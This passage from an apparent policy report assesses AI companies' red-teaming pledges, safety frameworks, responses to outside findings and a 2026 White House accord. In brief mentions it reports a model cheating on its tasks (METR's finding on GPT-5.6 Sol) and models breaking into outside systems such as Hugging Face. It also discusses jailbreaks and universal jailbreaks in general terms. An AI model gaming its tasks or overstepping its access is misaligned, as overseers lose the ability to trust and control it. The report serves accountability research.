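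Developers have adopted the idea only in part. When the proposal appeared, several already promised not to sue certain security researchers, but some, including Anthropic and Meta, kept the right to decide who had acted in good faith. A researcher who plans to publish something embarrassing can't rely much on such a promise. The promises also covered only security research, which doesn't obviously include getting a chatbot to say something racist or give dangerous medical advice.

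Companies have been more willing to protect testers they already work with. In 2025, OpenAI switched off account bans so that the UK institute could keep attacking its safeguards. An uninvited researcher sending the same messages would probably have lost her account. Reporting flaws anonymously might protect her, but most of the reporting systems that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed don't allow it.

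## Whether firms keep their pledges and act on findings

Even a tester with months of time, full access and the right to publish may make nobody safer if the company ignores her report. Three studies have examined whether AI companies keep their promises and act on outsiders' findings. All three relied on public documents, so they measured what companies had disclosed, which may be less than what the companies had done.

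### Scores for the 2023 White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that signed the commitments, fifteen in July and September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had used outside red teamers. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

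OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple earned 4 (13%). The average score was 53% overall but 35% on the red-teaming commitment. The red-teaming score depended on whether a company used internal red teams, whether it used external ones, and whether those teams covered all the risks named in the agreement.

| Companies | Red-teaming score | What their documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 100% | Internal and external red teaming that covered all the named risks |
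| Google, Meta, Nvidia | 67% | Internal and external red teaming, but not of all the named risks |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 33% | Internal red teaming only |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | 33% | External red teaming only |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | 0% | Nothing that the researchers accepted |

Inflection was one of the seven companies that pledged red teaming in July 2023, and it may not have broken that pledge despite its score of zero. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it required very little of a company that never built one. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, whichever version applied.

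A zero also doesn't prove that a company did no red teaming. The companies had promised to publish reports on their new models, but not evidence that they were keeping their other promises. The scores depend heavily on the documents. IBM, for example, got no points for red teaming but got one for reporting on adversarial testing that informed a release.

The overall scores have other problems. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, but most of them still got all four points for labeling such content, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. The paper also gives two averages, 17% and 23%, for protecting models from theft. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in a table.

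High scores don't show that the promises changed anything, either. OpenAI had outside experts testing GPT-4 almost a year before it promised the White House it would use them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment within six months, partly so that outsiders can tell which practices were new.

### Scores for safety frameworks

A company can easily keep its promises if it promises very little, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They compared twelve companies' frameworks with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

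Open-ended red teaming is meant to find unknown risks, but most of the companies scored close to zero on committing to look for them. Their frameworks mostly list dangers in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. Outside testers heard GPT-4o imitate the user's voice, a danger nobody would have put on such a list beforehand.

The companies also avoided saying how much risk they would accept, and none scored above 25% on this. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, which gives outsiders little to check. If a company instead promised to keep the annual chance of a disaster below 1 in 10,000, outsiders could at least ask how it had calculated that chance.

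AI companies can fairly object that nuclear operators had decades to develop their rules. The benchmark also comes from a proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so a low score partly measures how far a company is from his preferred approach. But the researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment any AI company had already made on each criterion.

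Like the White House study, this one provides little evidence of how companies behave. It acknowledges that a framework may not reflect what a company does, and it checked mainly whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Several companies have also revised their frameworks since. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July, for which seven experts graded nine companies. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The index found that the newer frameworks were fuller but that some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

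Some companies have not published a framework. Sixteen promised one at Seoul, but a year and a half later, METR's list of twelve companies with published frameworks included only ten of them. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen. The six missing companies were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai still had not published a framework.

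### How often companies respond to outside findings

The Belfer Center study of November 2026 is the only one of the three that examines what happened after a test. It identified 211 unfavorable findings in outsiders' reports, of which 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no adequate response from the company.

A response counted only if the company made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The change had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

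Suppose a toxicologist publishes a report that a chatbot gives out a working poison recipe, and the company blocks the recipe a week later. The study would record a response if the company described the new filter and credited her report, but not if it announced only "general safety improvements", even though the public would be equally safe from the recipe in both cases.

One objection to the study is that it counts unannounced fixes as inaction, and companies probably make many of them. OpenAI trains its models against large numbers of attacks at once, and may not know which outside report, if any, a given improvement addresses. It also said it was already working on most of the weaknesses that Anthropic found in its models in 2025, so it might not have credited Anthropic for the fixes. Companies also have a reason not to describe a new filter in detail, since doing so could help someone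 get around it.

For these reasons, 86% is best read as the maximum share of these findings that companies could have ignored. Still, companies would need to have silently fixed many of them for the record to look good. To have dealt with half of the 179 findings, they would need to have silently fixed about 65 of the 154, or 42%. To have dealt with 80%, they would need to have fixed 118, or 77%. Either is possible, but outsiders can rely only on what the companies say.

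Outsiders could check whether companies act on findings by repeating old attacks on current models, rewording them in case a company had blocked only the original text. If 70 out of 100 old jailbreaks no longer worked in any form, the companies would have dealt with those 70, whether or not they said so. The UK institute already retests OpenAI's safeguards this way, but nobody appears to have done it across the industry.

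Even when a silent fix works, documenting it lets other companies check their own models for the same flaw, customers learn that an older version is unsafe, and the tester check the repair. The Belfer researchers found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond "attributably and verifiably". One of them, Stephen Casper, has long argued for giving outside testers more access, so he isn't neutral about oversight, but the data support the conclusion.

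Governments did little with the findings either. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal rules on how companies must respond to findings, repair flaws and let others verify the repairs, modeled on the rules for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

### Cases in which a company documented its fix

OpenAI says it took no more than one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak. Both companies described the changes and credited the testers, so their responses look like the kind the Belfer researchers wanted.

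These cases show that a company can act quickly on an outsider's finding, but not how often it does. Both companies were already working with the testers, so the testers knew whom to tell and the staff took them seriously. The flaws were easy to demonstrate, and the companies could fix them without withdrawing a product. A stranger who reports that a model gives biased medical advice has none of these advantages. Some flaws are also harder to fix. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks, and no company can quickly stop that behavior by adding a filter.

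Companies may also respond more to accidents than to reports. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using new models internally before its staff used them widely. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a review before a model moved from research to staff use. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, also in July, which is a more likely reason for the change than the institute's recommendation.

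### Pledges that depend on competitors

Competition makes pledges harder to keep. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In December 2025, METR counted eight companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting development, including these four. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back" in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced the version in METR's comparison.

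OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has such a clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so the clause may not last.

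There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival's chatbot already gives poison recipes to anyone who asks, a second company protects few people by holding its own chatbot back. It also loses customers to the rival, which leaves it less money to spend on safety.

But this argument works only if one careless company is enough to do nearly all the damage. It fails for accidents that each company could cause separately. Suppose each company's model independently has a 1% chance per year of escaping control and causing a disaster. The annual risk of at least one disaster is then 1% with one company, 1.99% with two, and about 4.9% with five. Each company adds almost as much risk as the one before, so a rival's carelessness does little to justify a company's own.

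Conditional promises can also weaken one another. Suppose three companies each promise four weeks of outside testing unless a rival does less. If one rushes a release and allows only two weeks, the other two may cut their testing to match without breaking their promises. The next rushed release might get one week, and the others could match that too. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

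A company can avoid the problem by comparing its model with something that rivals can't change. In the frameworks that METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons was based on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compared its models with a world without generative AI. Meta instead asked whether its AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under that wording, an unchanged Meta model could drop below the threshold if a rival released an equally dangerous one.

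Weaker promises haven't always led to weaker conduct. Since 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI has twice stopped training some of its most capable models, and Anthropic has delayed its next one, without waiting for rivals to do the same. The companies had other reasons to be careful after their models broke into outside systems. But people who read only the frameworks would have underestimated what these companies were willing to do, and they have no assurance that the companies would do it again.

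### Promises that are hard to break

Vague wording lets a company relax its standards without changing the text. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. xAI's framework, as METR quoted it, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A company that promises only to consider a pause could discuss one briefly, decide against it and truthfully say that it followed its framework.

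Such wording also makes it harder for California to fine firms for breaking a framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

Even a clear threshold may not bind the people in charge. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous abilities. The institute also said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. If a red team got a model to produce a working poison recipe the day before launch, whether the company released the model might depend more on who had the power to stop it than on the quality of the test.

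Frameworks can also get weaker from one version to the next. Stelling and colleagues found several cases and noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment without a list of changes and the reasons for them.

### Late and missing system cards

Competing companies have a reason to release a model first and write the report later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, because it did not consider it a frontier model.

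Each of these companies may have tested its model properly before release, but outsiders had no card to check for several weeks, or at all in the case of GPT-4.1. Calling a model "experimental" is also a weak excuse when the public can use it, since a poison recipe from an experimental chatbot is as dangerous as one from any other.

Missing reports were common before then. Wang and colleagues credited only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with publishing adequate safety evaluations by the end of 2024. They gave Google and Meta no credit for reporting the adversarial tests behind their release decisions, although all seven original signatories had promised to publish such results.

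Under California's SB 53, a large developer could now break the law by publishing a model card three weeks late if it had published nothing else about the model's risks. But this duty to publish doesn't cover models below the statute's computing threshold.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a new set of promises at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company agreed to have technical safety controls, an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to check compliance.

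The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

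The news site Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no penalty.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
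| Red teaming | Internal and external, with a list of risks to cover | Not mentioned in the deadlines |
| Outside check on the company | None | An external auditor hired by each company |
| Publication | Reports on new models, including adversarial tests | A roadmap for safety controls |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Penalties | None | None |

The new promises are easier to check than the old ones. Wang and colleagues had to interpret phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams", and their two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers. Anyone should be able to find out whether Meta has hired an auditor by 31 December, if Meta names the auditor.

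However, a company could meet every deadline without improving its testing, because it will set its own "minimum internal standards" and could match them to what it already does. The published deadlines don't specify what the auditor may see, how independent the auditor must be, whether the auditor's report will be public or when the audit must be finished. Even the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes weeks to a few months, so an auditor hired on 31 December would be unlikely to report before February.

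The Illinois law is stricter about access, publication and independence, but its audits don't begin until 2028. If the six companies keep to their dates, the accord will bring in auditors a year earlier, and in every state. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among the six. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, in which case the details the companies have left open would become the subject of lobbying.
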